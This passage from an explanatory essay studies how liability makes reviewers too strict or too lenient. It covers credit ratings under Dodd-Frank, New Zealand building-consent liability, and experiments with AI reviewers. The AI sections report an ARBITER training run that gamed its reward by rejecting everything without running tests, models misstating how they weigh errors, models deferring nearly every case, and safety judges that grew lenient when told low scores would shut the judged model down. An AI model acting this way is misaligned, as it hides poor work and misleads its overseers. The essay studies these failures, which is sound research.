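The law can still matter, because a lawsuit can expose embarrassing documents and further damage an agency's reputation. But the agencies might have become stricter even without the Act, since the crisis had already damaged their reputations. Dimitrov and colleagues offer some evidence that the Act mattered. The effects became stronger as they moved the start of the "after" period from July 2009, when the bill first appeared, to July 2010, when it became law.

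They also looked at the 2001 recession. Ratings became stricter after it too, with more false warnings, although Congress had passed nothing like Dodd-Frank. But that change was not linked to reputation, and downgrades affected share prices as much as before. Some of the overall rise in false warnings after 2010 may therefore be normal after a recession, so the difference between industries is better evidence that the Act had an effect.

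### A different starting point

Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, reached a more favourable conclusion by separating the crisis from the calmer years before it. They studied 1,180 downgrades from January 2003 to May 2014 and classified companies as simple or complex in three ways: by whether they were financial firms, by how many business lines they had and by how many geographical segments they had. The ranges in the table cover all three classifications.

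| Average fall in a bond's price around a downgrade | Before the crisis | During the crisis | After Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple companies | 0.50–0.53% | 0.96–2.11% | 0.73–0.96% |
| Complex companies | 0.46–0.52% | 1.43–2.33% | 0.10–0.31% |

Downgrades moved prices most during the crisis, when investors were nervous. Downgrades of simple companies seem to have been less informative after the Act than during the crisis, but they were more informative than before the crisis. For complex companies, the change from the pre-crisis years was not significant after allowing for other differences.

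Dimitrov and colleagues used January 2006 to July 2010 as their "before" period, and the crisis made up more than half of it. Their results held when they controlled for market conditions, but the calmer years are probably still a fairer baseline for judging how much investors learn from a downgrade. However, Jankowitsch and colleagues didn't count false warnings. Agencies could have given more companies speculative ratings and also investigated simple companies more carefully before downgrading them.

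Their explanation is that research costs more for complex companies, so the same legal pressure may not be enough to make it worthwhile. But Dodd-Frank also required federal agencies to stop writing credit ratings into their rules. Those rules had given investors a reason to want high ratings even if the ratings contained little information. Insurers and mutual funds still depend most on ratings, for their capital requirements or investment rules, and the improvement came mainly from bonds they held in small amounts. The new liability covered all the bonds, so this pattern suggests that removing the old rules also contributed.

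Toscano (2020), cited by Jankowitsch and colleagues, also disagrees with Dimitrov and colleagues. Toscano found that agencies did become more protective of their reputations after the Act, but did so by making their ratings more informative. An earlier episode also shows that pressure can improve ratings. Dimitrov and colleagues cite Cheng and Neamtiu, who found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, agencies downgraded companies sooner and rated them more accurately.

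Stricter ratings can still hurt the companies that receive them. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that low-rated companies cut their borrowing and investment after the Act, compared with similar unrated companies. The paper attributes this to fear of a further downgrade. Some of the harm from excessive caution may therefore come from projects that companies never start.

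### The rule that agencies refused to work under

One part of Dodd-Frank led to avoidance behaviour within days. It made agencies liable as "experts" for errors in a new bond's official documents if those documents quoted their ratings. The agencies responded by refusing permission to quote them. New structured products couldn't be sold without ratings in their documents, so the market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for those products. The rule stayed in force for corporate bonds, but agencies could avoid liability by continuing to withhold permission. The harshest liability in the Act therefore had almost no chance to make ratings more accurate.

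The SEC was slow to implement other parts of the Act. According to Dimitrov and colleagues, by April 2014 it had still not issued final rules on agencies' internal controls or on keeping ratings separate from sales. It also had not created a system to stop issuers of structured products from choosing who rated them, which the Act required it to do after a study. Such a system would have been the closest equivalent to the experiment in Gujarat, where random assignment and central payment made pollution auditors much more honest. In the period these studies mostly cover, agencies faced heavier penalties, but their customers still chose and paid them.

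### When a council pays for an insolvent builder

In New Zealand, a building consent authority checks the plans before construction, inspects the work and certifies the finished building. If it carelessly passes defective work, the owner can sue it along with the builder, the designer and anyone else at fault. The current rule is joint and several liability, which lets the owner collect the whole loss from any one of them. Under proportionate liability, each would pay only for its own share of the blame.

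Suppose a new house leaks and costs $500,000 to repair. A court holds the builder 80 per cent responsible and the council 20 per cent, because its inspector should have noticed the fault. If the builder can pay, the council ends up paying $100,000 under either rule. If the builder is insolvent, the amount the council pays depends heavily on the rule.

| Rule | Council pays | Owner must cover |
|---|---|---|
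| Joint and several liability | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Proportionate liability | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which is responsible for building law, gives an example in its *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025). A court found Auckland Council 20 per cent responsible for defects in Nautilus, a 12-storey apartment building. Only one of the other five defendants was still solvent, and it could not pay much, so the council paid about 95 per cent of the $24 million total, or roughly $23 million instead of $5 million.

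Cases like this became common after the "leaky homes" crisis of the late 1990s and 2000s, when water got into an estimated 42,000 buildings at a cost of $11.3 billion. A builder or developer can close a company once a project is finished, but a council has to keep operating. The consultancy Sapere, cited by MBIE, estimates that absent parties cost councils about $332 million extra between 2008 and 2018.

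The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, reviewed the rule in 1998 and 2014 and both times recommended keeping it, because it thought innocent owners should be compensated. In 2014 it accepted that councils had become insurers of last resort and proposed a cap on what they pay. MBIE later worked on a cap of 20 per cent, roughly the share of liability that courts had assigned to councils in leaky-homes cases.

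### The evidence that councils became too cautious

The government gives two reasons for changing the rule. One is fairness to ratepayers, which doesn't depend on how councils behave. The other is that liability made councils "risk-averse", so they examine plans and building work excessively and delay construction. The theory makes this second claim plausible, because other people pay for most of the councils' caution, as they do when engineers specify heavier beams than a building needs.

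MBIE's impact statement offers little direct evidence of this, though. It gives no figures for how long excessive scrutiny delays projects or how many requests for information are unnecessary, and it doesn't compare councils that have paid large claims with those that haven't. MBIE says that its economic analysis produced no usable data, that most claims end in confidential settlements and that it had little time. It relied mostly on legal principles, consultation and experience abroad. A review panel judged that the statement only "partially meets" the government's quality standards because information was limited.

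An earlier MBIE evaluation of the consent system provides more detailed testimony. It drew on 43 interviews with 59 people, as well as surveys and site visits in 2021 (*Evaluation background and purpose*). Many people in the industry saw councils as risk-averse, which *Discussion of underlying causes* calls a likely response to the bills for leaky homes. But MBIE acknowledged in the executive summary that there had been little robust evidence for complaints that the system was inefficient. Builders and designers also have an interest in blaming delays on the council, just as doctors do in blaming unnecessary tests on the courts.

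A building authority must decide on an application within 20 working days, but the clock stops while it waits for the applicant to answer a request for further information. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported MBIE data showing that an estimated 64.3 per cent of applications drew at least one such request. Half of those applications took 25 working days or more from start to finish, and applicants typically took 11.6 working days to reply.

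A request for information isn't necessarily a false rejection. In Under Construction's *BCAs reject Government statement*, Ian McCormick, who runs building consents at Auckland Council, says that incomplete, poor or very complex applications attract the most requests. Finding out who is right would require checking a sample of requests to see how many uncovered a real problem, and neither the government nor its critics seem to have done this.

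Councils have also become faster without any change in liability. In *Building Consent System Productivity On The Rise*, Chris Penk, then the building minister, announced in June 2025 that delays had fallen since the government began publishing each authority's performance. The government also set a target for inspections. In the June quarter of 2026, building authorities completed 97.8 per cent of about 87,000 inspections within three working days, according to the New Zealand Government's *Speech: Constructive 2026*. Unlike liability, publicity and targets give councils a reason to avoid delay. But the figures don't show whether councils were less strict, because an inspector can arrive the next day and still fail sound work.

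### From the 2025 decision to the 2026 election

In August 2025 the Cabinet agreed to replace joint and several liability with proportionate liability. RNZ (2025) reported that the government hoped to pass a law by mid-2026. Ankit Sharma, who heads the Master Builders association, told RNZ that people who carry an unfair share of the risk protect themselves by creating red tape.

The Building Amendment Bill passed its first reading on 2 July 2026, according to the governing National Party's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026). The bill would apply proportionate liability to projects that receive consent at least a year after it becomes law. MBIE's official explanation, *Building Amendment Bill* (2026), sets out two main protections for owners. Most residential work worth $100,000 or more would need a home warranty, covering defects for at least one year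 and structural defects for ten. Architects, engineers and other designers would have to carry professional indemnity insurance so that they can pay their share of a claim.

The bill didn't pass before the election. In early September it was still before a select committee, whose report was due on 29 December, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Building Amendment Bill* (2026). News Wire's *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026) reports that Parliament last sat on 23 September and that more than 60 unfinished bills lapsed, including 25 in select committees. This bill was apparently one of them, in which case the new Parliament would have to revive it or start again.

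Whether it will do so is unclear. The governing coalition fell short of a majority and needs the support of the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power (Reuters, *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*, 2026). Joint and several liability still applies, so no one can yet observe how councils would behave without it.

### Uncompensated owners and lighter checks

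The main objection to the reform is that the owner of the leaky house has to find $400,000. A warranty would cover some of that, but only if insurers will sell one. The bill would let the government suspend the warranty and insurance requirements for up to two years at a time if cover became unavailable or too expensive. Rickard, of the construction insurance firm Builtin, argues in Under Construction's *No benefit whatsoever under proposed liability regime* that owners would then need a government-backed scheme. Builtin sells cover to builders, so it has a stake in how the market develops, but the risk he describes is real because owners would be most exposed when insurers had lost confidence in new buildings.

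Councils might also check less carefully. If liability makes them cautious, reducing it should lead them to miss more defects as well as reject sound work less often. MBIE's list of the reform's costs includes adjustment costs and uncompensated owners, but not extra defects. *Understanding how well the building consent system is aligned with its intent*, MBIE's earlier evaluation, found broad agreement that the system largely succeeds in making buildings comply with the code, so less careful checking could reduce compliance.

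In the leaky-house example, suppose that a needless rejection costs the council $5,000 in staff time and complaints, and costs everyone together $20,000, including the builder's delay. Under the threshold rule, a council minimising its own costs would reject whenever the chance of a defect exceeds 1 per cent under joint and several liability with an insolvent builder, or about 4.8 per cent under proportionate liability. The best threshold for society is about 3.8 per cent. In this example, the current rule of joint and several liability makes the council much too strict, and proportionate liability would make it slightly too lenient.

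If a needless rejection cost all parties a total of only $6,000, the best threshold would be about 1.2 per cent, and the current rule would be nearly right. The most important figure for the debate is therefore the cost of needless delay, which MBIE couldn't supply. A cap on councils' payments would raise the same problem, since it would also reduce what they pay for a missed defect.

MBIE gives "low certainty" to its estimate that owners will benefit from more efficient consents, because some councils will probably stay risk-averse. The bill would also require councils to make sure that a home warranty is in place before they grant consent, according to Simpson Grierson's *Big changes to liability for building work*. Proportionate liability would not reduce what a council owes when it is entirely to blame. MBIE mentions a hospital case in which a court found Masterton District Council 100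 per cent negligent. The damages claimed were more than $90 million.

### What Australia can and can't show

Australian states moved to proportionate liability in the 1990s and early 2000s, and New Zealand's government used them as its model. Officials from New South Wales, Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory told MBIE that they support the rule, but as part of a system that also includes compulsory home warranty insurance, insurance for builders and building surveyors, licensing, and ways of settling disputes.

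Those protections have needed repeated changes. In most of Australia, home warranty insurance pays only if the builder is insolvent, dead or missing, and repairs can take more than two years. Queensland's scheme pays the owner first and then pursues whoever was responsible. Victoria passed a law in 2025 to adopt a similar scheme, and in June 2026 it was moving towards compulsory insurance against apartment defects, according to *Victoria moves closer to mandating apartment defect insurance* (Libatique, 2026). Australia's experience supports the warning that proportionate liability leaves a gap in owners' protection, and suggests that closing it takes years.

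There is much less evidence about caution. MBIE collected the views of Australian officials, insurers and lawyers, but presented no figures on whether building reviewers there rejected sound work less often or missed more defects after the change. New Zealand could still collect such figures before changing its own rule. MBIE has suggested tracking requests for information, litigation and insurance premiums. Tracking these would help show whether councils become less cautious, but not whether they were too cautious before, because a leak that an inspector misses may take years to appear.

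## Experiments with AI reviewers that are penalised for missed defects

Researchers can give two copies of an AI reviewer the same training, penalise only one for missed defects, and count the missed defects and false alarms of both on the same work. Nobody can run that test on auditors or pathologists. Deng and colleagues ran it with ARBITER, their model for judging solutions to programming-contest problems.

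### Two training runs that differ in one penalty

Deng and colleagues compared two versions of the model after 80 rounds of training, one trained with the half-point penalty for accepting a faulty program and one without. They tested both on 900 programs that five language models and five human competitors had written for the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. The contests' official tests determined which programs were sound, and there were two faulty programs for every sound one.

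On the hard problems, the penalty raised the precision of acceptances (the share of accepted programs that were sound) from 77.78 to 80.98 per cent. It lowered recall (the share of sound programs that the model accepted) from 76.67 to 62.86 per cent. The paper gives only percentages, but multiplying them out by the size of the test set yields these counts:

| | Faulty programs accepted, no penalty | Faulty programs accepted, with penalty | Sound programs rejected, no penalty | Sound programs rejected, with penalty |
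|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems (420 faulty, 210 sound) | 46 | 31 | 49 | 78 |
| Easy problems (180 faulty, 90 sound) | 2 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| All problems | 48 | 31 | 59 | 93 |

The penalty prevented 17 missed defects and added 34 false rejections, or two for each extra defect caught. The share of faulty programs accepted fell by about 3 percentage points, while the share of sound programs rejected rose by about 11. ARBITER fits the prediction better than the Swedish auditors do, because their miss rate changed more than their false rejection rate.

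On this test set, the penalty does more good than harm if a missed defect is more than twice as bad as a false rejection. That threshold depends on the test set's unusual mix of programs. If only 100 of 1,000 programs were faulty, then at the error rates from the hard problems, the penalty would prevent about four missed defects and add 124 false rejections. A missed defect would then have to be about 35 times as bad as a false rejection to justify the penalty.

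Each setting had only one training run, and reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different models from the same recipe. If the programs are treated as independent, the rise in false rejections on the hard problems is too large to put down to chance. The fall from 46 to 31 missed defects is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 per cent of the time. Deng and colleagues say the comparison establishes the direction of the trade-off, but they don't recommend either setting for every use.

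These experiments also tested only one size of penalty on one kind of task, and error rates can vary widely with the material reviewed. When the finished ARBITER reviewed successive drafts by another model, GPT-OSS-120B, it rejected fewer than 3 per cent of the sound programs and accepted almost 10 per cent of the faulty ones.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports a second training experiment, in which a model is trained both to answer questions and to check answers. Here too, the checker accepted wrong answers less often when that error was penalised more heavily than when wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting answers were penalised equally. The comparison did not measure how many right answers the stricter checker rejected.

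### Paying for proof

ARBITER ultimately left out the penalty for accepting faulty programs because it meant losing too many correct solutions. Accepting a faulty program can stop somebody from fixing it, but a false rejection can throw away a correct one. ARBITER instead changed how the model earned its reward for rejecting programs.

An earlier trial run, which rewarded the model only for giving the right verdict, had shown why the change was needed. Because 85 per cent of the training programs were faulty, a model could have been right that often by rejecting every program without looking. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56 and 58 per cent. The model had tools that let it run the program on test inputs, and its use of them fell from about 4.9 times per case to less than once on average. By the end, it didn't use them at all in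 more than 70 per cent of attempts.

This happened without any special penalty for missed defects. Rejecting was the easiest way to be right, as it is for a busy human reviewer who loses nothing by turning sound work away. Similarly, the laboratory research on accountability found that people judged only on results tend to search less thoroughly for information.

In the final design, a bare rejection is worth very little. Besides its verdict, the model submits a short program that generates a test input on which the candidate should fail. The developers' own system runs that input against the candidate and against a known correct solution. A correct rejection can earn up to a full point, in these parts:

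| What the model achieves | Reward |
|---|---|
| It correctly rejects a faulty program | 0.05 |
| Its input generator runs | 0.05 |
| The input obeys the rules of the problem | 0.10 |
| The input makes the program fail | 0.75 |
| It names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

The model doesn't have to supply an input that breaks a program if the program won't compile, because it never runs. Correctly accepting a sound program earns the full point without proof, because failing to find a fault doesn't prove that a program is sound. The model can therefore still earn the point by guessing "accepted" when the program is sound.

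This reward favours accepting doubtful programs. Suppose the model has searched for an input that breaks a program and found none. Rejecting the program then gives a reward of at most 0.20 if it is faulty, while accepting it gives 1 if it is sound. Assuming that a wrong rejection gives 0, accepting has the higher expected reward until the chance of a fault exceeds 1/1.2, or 83 per cent. The half-point penalty lowers that threshold to 1/1.7, or 59 per cent.

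If a reviewer's probabilities are right, a threshold above one half should make it reject fewer sound programs than faulty ones. ARBITER rejected two sound programs for each extra faulty one it caught. This is probably because it learned how often to expect faults from a training set that was 85 per cent faulty, while the test set was 67 per cent faulty. A program that seems 59 per cent likely to be faulty under the first mix is only about 34 per cent likely to be faulty under the second. At a threshold of 34 per cent, a reviewer rejects about two sound programs for each extra faulty one it catches, which is close to ARBITER's result. An AI reviewer can therefore be too strict because its training set contained a higher share of faulty work than it sees in use.

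Further training without the penalty worked better on the hard problems than the penalty had. These counts also come from multiplying out the published percentages, and those in the top and bottom rows are approximate:

| Version, on the hard problems | Faulty programs accepted (of 420) | Sound programs rejected (of 210) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with the same tools, before training | 89 | 81 |
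| After 80 rounds, no penalty | 46 | 49 |
| After 80 rounds, with penalty | 31 | 78 |
| Finished ARBITER, longer training, no penalty | 28 | 68 |

The finished model accepted fewer faulty programs and rejected fewer sound ones than the penalised version. But it caught 18 more faults and rejected 19 more sound programs than the unpenalised version at 80 rounds, so the extra training had also made it stricter. The clearest improvement in telling faulty programs from sound ones came early, when both kinds of error fell. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a much larger model, accepted 16 faulty programs and rejected 41 sound ones on the same problems without running any code.

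Requiring proof also helps the owner of a rejected program, who can run the input that the model supplied and see whether the program fails. A company that receives a going-concern warning has no such test. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of ARBITER's written explanations. Where the model had claimed a bug and supplied an input, the input broke the program for 72 per cent of the correct explanations and 10 per cent of the wrong or empty ones.

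### Costs stated in the instructions

Most people who use an AI reviewer can't retrain it, but they can tell it how bad each kind of error is. If they rate missed defects as more serious, a reviewer that follows decision theory should lower its rejection threshold in proportion, without changing its estimate of the risk.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested models on four kinds of medical diagnosis, including heart disease and diabetes. They asked each model how likely a patient was to have the disease, and separately asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They then worked out what weighting of the possible outcomes would best explain the model's choices. For example, if a model diagnosed the disease whenever it put the chance above 20 per cent, it was acting as though a missed case were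 four times as bad as a false alarm.

When the researchers stated the costs in the prompt, the models' choices usually moved in the right direction, though some moved too little and others too far. GPT-5's choices moved the wrong way in an eighth of the settings when it reasoned at length and in a quarter when it barely reasoned. DeepSeek-R1's did so more often than GPT-5's at either level of reasoning.

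The models also described their own behaviour inaccurately. When asked how they weighted the two kinds of error, they tended to exaggerate how much worse they treated a missed case than a false alarm. The weights they reported matched between 24 and 60 per cent of their decisions, depending on the model and the question, whereas weights inferred from their choices matched 61 to 82 per cent. Radiologists' accounts of their own caution also matched their records poorly. Developers therefore have to measure an AI reviewer's decisions to find out how cautious it is.

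Several models deferred almost every case in some tasks. This resembles avoidance behaviour, because a model that never decides makes no diagnostic errors. Giving the models a probability in the prompt made them decide more often, even when the probability was their own earlier estimate.

### Why reasoning matters

The weakest results come from older models that had to answer immediately. Liu and colleagues gave four models 768 patients' records and cost ratios as high as 20 to 1 in either direction. The models responded correctly in only two of twelve combinations of model and wording. Both successes came from the larger models with the original wording. Neither model passed when the costs were reworded as "A missed diagnosis is 20-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert", which means much the same as the original.

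In most of the failures, a bigger number shifted the answers in the same direction regardless of which error it described. Liu and colleagues could tell from the models' internal activity which error was worse according to the prompt, and could use that activity to estimate the patient's risk about as well as standard statistical methods do. The models therefore had both pieces of information but mostly failed to combine them. They gave one-word answers with no room to reason first, so the study is weak evidence about models that do.

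*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested reasoning directly. A model made a prediction, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then chose between acting on it and passing the decision to a person. The prompt included the accuracy of such predictions. If a wrong action costs four times as much as passing the decision on, the model should pass it on whenever accuracy is below 75 per cent. The table shows how often two models made the choice with the lower expected cost.

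| Model | Neither | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Stating the penalties barely helped the smaller Qwen model until it could reason about them. Both models improved greatly when stated penalties were combined with more reasoning, though the figures are rough because the runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition.

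Training on worked examples of the calculation brought Qwen to 100 per cent on all four types of task in the original wording, including one it hadn't trained on. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model made one up, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and its score fell to about 84 per cent. With a cost ratio of 4, where the choice depends most on the exact figure, it scored between 48 and 68 per cent. Training a model to apply a threshold is evidently much easier than training it to estimate how likely it is to be wrong.

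More recent models respond better when told how serious each kind of error is. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked models whether patients in 1,248 written cases needed emergency care. The prompts described a missed emergency as anywhere from a tenth as bad as a needless referral to a hundred times as bad. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely across most of this range, even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted their decisions in the right direction but by less than the ratio required, especially at the extremes. Small models without reasoning hardly adjusted theirs.

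One triage result goes against the prediction that a penalty adds more false rejections than it removes missed defects. When GPT-5-mini was prompted to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50 per cent, with no increase in needless referrals. On a wider set of cases, which included patients who could perhaps have waited a day or two, the share rose by roughly 30 per cent and needless referrals rose slightly.

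Under the threshold rule, a reviewer that already used its own probability estimates consistently couldn't improve in this way without a trade-off. Yamin and colleagues examined ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini and had caught only 48 per cent of emergencies in an earlier study. The service caught fewer emergencies than the model's probability estimates should have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. Telling the model how much each kind of error matters may therefore have made its decisions more consistent as well as more cautious. This explanation is tentative because the researchers couldn't reproduce the service's exact set-up.

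### When the penalty changes the estimate

Auditors in Blay's experiment read the same evidence more pessimistically when litigation was more likely. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, looked for a similar effect in AI code reviewers. They used 360 reported problems in real software, each with one proposed fix that passed its tests and one that failed. Four reviewers saw the same fixes under two sets of instructions. One set penalised accepting a faulty fix and rejecting a sound one equally, and the other penalised accepting a faulty fix ten times as heavily.

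The higher penalty changed the reviewers' stated probability that a fix was faulty by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, although the evidence was identical. Much of this was ordinary variation between answers, but for three of the four reviewers, the change was clearly larger than when Kudum and colleagues repeated the same prompt. Some reviewers' estimates rose on average and others' fell, whereas the auditors' estimates drifted in one direction.

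Part of the change seems to come from the reviewer copying a number in its prompt. The prompt stated that the reviewer should reject at a probability of about 9.1 per cent or more. In a subset of 80 cases where a second model had raised no alarm, Mistral's reviewer gave exactly that threshold as its estimate 37 times. It never did so in the matched cases where the prompt didn't contain the number.

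The reviewers were far too lenient given the penalties in the prompt. Each problem had one sound fix, so rejecting both fixes every time would have incurred a penalty of 1 unit per problem. The reviewers' decisions incurred between 1.4 and 3.7 units per problem. GPT-5.5 had the highest penalty, which means it accepted at least 27 per cent of the faulty fixes. It was also the best of the four at estimating the risk when the prompt didn't mention penalties, so a more capable reviewer won't necessarily handle a penalty better.

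Kudum and colleagues then asked for probabilities under equal costs and used ordinary code to apply the 9.1 per cent threshold. This reduced the cost for all four reviewers, to between 1.00 and 1.13, but it meant accepting at most 2.25 per cent of the fixes. Adding the second model's risk score didn't help at that threshold, and the combined system accepted no fixes.

A reviewer that exactly follows a ten-to-one penalty can reject nearly all sound work, because it accepts a fix only when it is at least 91 per cent sure that the fix is sound. Half of these fixes were faulty, and the reviewers could seldom be that sure. When both kinds of error were penalised equally, the combined system accepted between 58 and 68 per cent. A developer who wants to keep the heavy penalty and still accept useful work needs better evidence about each fix, or fixes that are more often sound.

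The code reviewers did much worse than the triage models, but their task was harder. The triage models could rank patients by urgency almost perfectly, so they could catch more emergencies without many false alarms. Yamin and colleagues also asked for the probability and the decision in separate queries, while Kudum and colleagues asked for both at once, so the stated penalties could have affected the probability estimate.

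### Strict and lenient wording

Instructions can also set the threshold without using numbers. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked five models to judge from records of AI agents' actions whether each agent had acted safely. A strict policy counted any violation, and a lenient one covered the same risks but counted only clear and significant violations. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 32 to 71 per cent of the verdicts, depending on the model. Of the 516 changes, 515 were from "unsafe" to "safe".

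A sentence or two of wording can thus change a reviewer's caution more than the half-point penalty changed ARBITER's. The drawback is that edits that don't alter a policy's meaning can also change verdicts. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts, beyond the variation from asking the same question twice. GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable model tested, showed no such extra changes. Weng and colleagues tested only one model of that class, so it isn't clear how far greater capability solves the problem.

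### When the consequences fall on the work under review

Telling an AI reviewer that its verdicts have consequences for the models it judges can make it less strict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge whether 1,520 answers by AI systems were safe. Some prompts did not mention consequences. In others, the researchers added that models with consistently low scores would be retrained or permanently shut down, or that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of people.

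The largest change was in DeepSeek-R1's verdicts on subtly harmful answers to one set of questions. It flagged 33.1 per cent of them as unsafe when consequences weren't mentioned, and 23.3 per cent when it was told that high scores would lead to wide use. Most other changes were much smaller. Across the two sets of safety questions, the share of answers flagged fell in 46 of the 72 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. The Qwen judge's verdicts hardly changed on one set, and where they did change, they mostly became stricter.

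Sometimes the judges also flagged fewer of the safe answers. On the other set, the share of safe answers that the Qwen judge flagged fell from 10 to 7.3 per cent. A higher rejection threshold would produce this pattern of fewer false rejections and more missed defects.

The threshold rule can explain some of this leniency. When low scores will get a model shut down, a false rejection does more harm, so a judge who knows this has a reason to be lenient, much as an auditor might hesitate to issue a warning that could bankrupt the client. The rule can't explain how the judges responded to wide use. Missing a harmful answer matters more if millions of people will rely on a model, so the judges should have become stricter. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training models to be agreeable may have made them avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high, but they didn't test this.

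The experiment is a poor guide to liability because the consequences fell on the model under review rather than on the reviewer. Gupta and colleagues didn't try the equivalent of liability, which would be telling the reviewer that it would be retrained or replaced if it passed a harmful answer. Their result shows that a vague reference to high stakes can make a reviewer more lenient, so developers who want a stricter one should say which error they are worried about.

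DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A keyword search of that reasoning found no mention of the consequences, though it could have missed indirect references. Still, a reviewer's stated reasons may not show what affected its verdict.

### What carries over from human reviewers

An AI reviewer has no savings, licence or career to protect. A penalty in training makes some responses less likely, whether or not the model has anything resembling fear. Much of the human evidence therefore has no direct counterpart. Radiologists, for instance, greatly overestimated their risk of a lawsuit, but the developer sets the size of a training penalty and applies it thousands of times instead of once in a career.

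The threshold calculation applies to AI reviewers as well as human ones, and so does the incentive to reject work without examining it. Both appeared in ARBITER's training, even though no lawyers or insurers were involved. The research on judging human reviewers by their methods as well as their results is also relevant, because a developer can check every test a model ran before it reached its verdict, while a court has to rely on what the pathologist wrote down.

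Liability can change a human reviewer's threshold only indirectly, and nobody can observe that threshold. A developer can set an AI reviewer's threshold directly by asking for a probability, keeping the penalties for errors out of the prompt and applying the threshold in code, as Kudum and colleagues did. The developer can then change the threshold quickly without affecting the estimate. How well this works depends on the accuracy of the estimates, so the developer needs cases with known outcomes to check whether fixes rated as 10 per cent risky fail about a tenth of the time.

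Developers can also penalise both missed defects and false rejections, which the law rarely does. In training, the developer already knows which items are sound and can deduct reward for each one the model rejects. This works like the fee that Takáts proposed for each report a bank files. ARBITER's reward has a similar effect, since an unsupported rejection receives almost no reward even when it is right.

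This kind of proof is easy to check in programming because a computer can run the failing input in seconds. A reviewer who suspects that a company will fail, or that a borderline mole is dangerous, can't offer comparable proof. In such fields, a developer would have to penalise false rejections directly, using old cases whose outcomes are known. Those records have the same gaps as the ones used to study human reviewers; for example, nobody can find out whether a mole that a surgeon removed would have been harmless.

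The reward also needs to penalise deferral. A reward that punishes only wrong verdicts would encourage a model to pass every awkward case to a person, much as an auditor can resign from a client. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju therefore count the person's time as a cost. If a wrong decision costs $100 and a person's review costs $25, the model should decide for itself whenever it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. If the reward treats the person's time as free, the model should decide only when it is certain.

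## AI reviewers in use: which way they lean and who sets the balance

AI reviewers can be too lenient or too strict even without a liability-style penalty. Which way they lean depends a good deal on how they work, and some apparent strictness comes from programming mistakes.

### Lenient judges and strict programs

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Language models used as judges mostly err towards accepting answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a judge accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. Simple programs that compare an answer with an answer key usually err towards rejecting, because they may not recognise that "0.5" and "1/2" are equal. On the same problems, one such program accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4 per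 cent of right ones.

Some models are strict too. AceMath-7B-RM, which scores mathematics answers, accepted only 2 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones. Researchers had made the wrong answers artificially, which may have made them easier to spot.

AI judges are often lenient for reasons that have little to do with weighing wrong approvals against wrong rejections. Some approve an answer that consists only of a colon. One checker that worked without an answer key caught 68 per cent of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one. It also rejected almost half of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but fewer than 1 per cent of those to the easiest quarter. Changing its threshold wouldn't have fixed both the missed errors and the wrong rejections.

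AI models seem much stricter when they write a checking program than when they judge the work themselves. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write such programs for 222 tasks, such as exchanging an item for a shop's customer or fixing a bug in a software library. They then ran each program on valid and invalid solutions that the model hadn't seen. All 19 models' programs were better at rejecting invalid work than at accepting valid work. GPT-6-astra did best overall, but its programs accepted only 67.4 per cent of valid solutions on average and rejected 94.6 per cent of invalid ones.

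Programs that rejected every solution to their task, good or bad, produced 88 to 96 per cent of each model's false rejections in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed. In a separate batch from GPT-6-astra, about a third of the programs rejected everything. By a rough calculation, the others rejected only a few per cent of valid solutions.

Yin and colleagues traced some of the failures to rules that weren't in the task. One program for a banking task left a harmless query off its list of permitted operations, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. Another searched an order for office items using keywords that didn't include headphones. The models had tested these programs, but they either tried only solutions that the mistaken rule allowed or never got a correct solution to pass. Telling the model to worry less about missed defects probably wouldn't help here. Running each program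 on several different correct solutions should expose many of the mistakes, though Yin and colleagues didn't test how well that works.

A reviewer can also raise too many false alarms and still miss most real problems. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested code-review tools on 1,000 proposed changes to open-source software, half of which had no known problem. The best-scoring combination of tool and model found 23 per cent of the known problems, and only 17 per cent of its comments matched one. Comments counted as false alarms if they didn't match a problem human reviewers had raised, so some of the false alarms may have been correct. The tools ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models probably do better.

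### What a finding has to be worth

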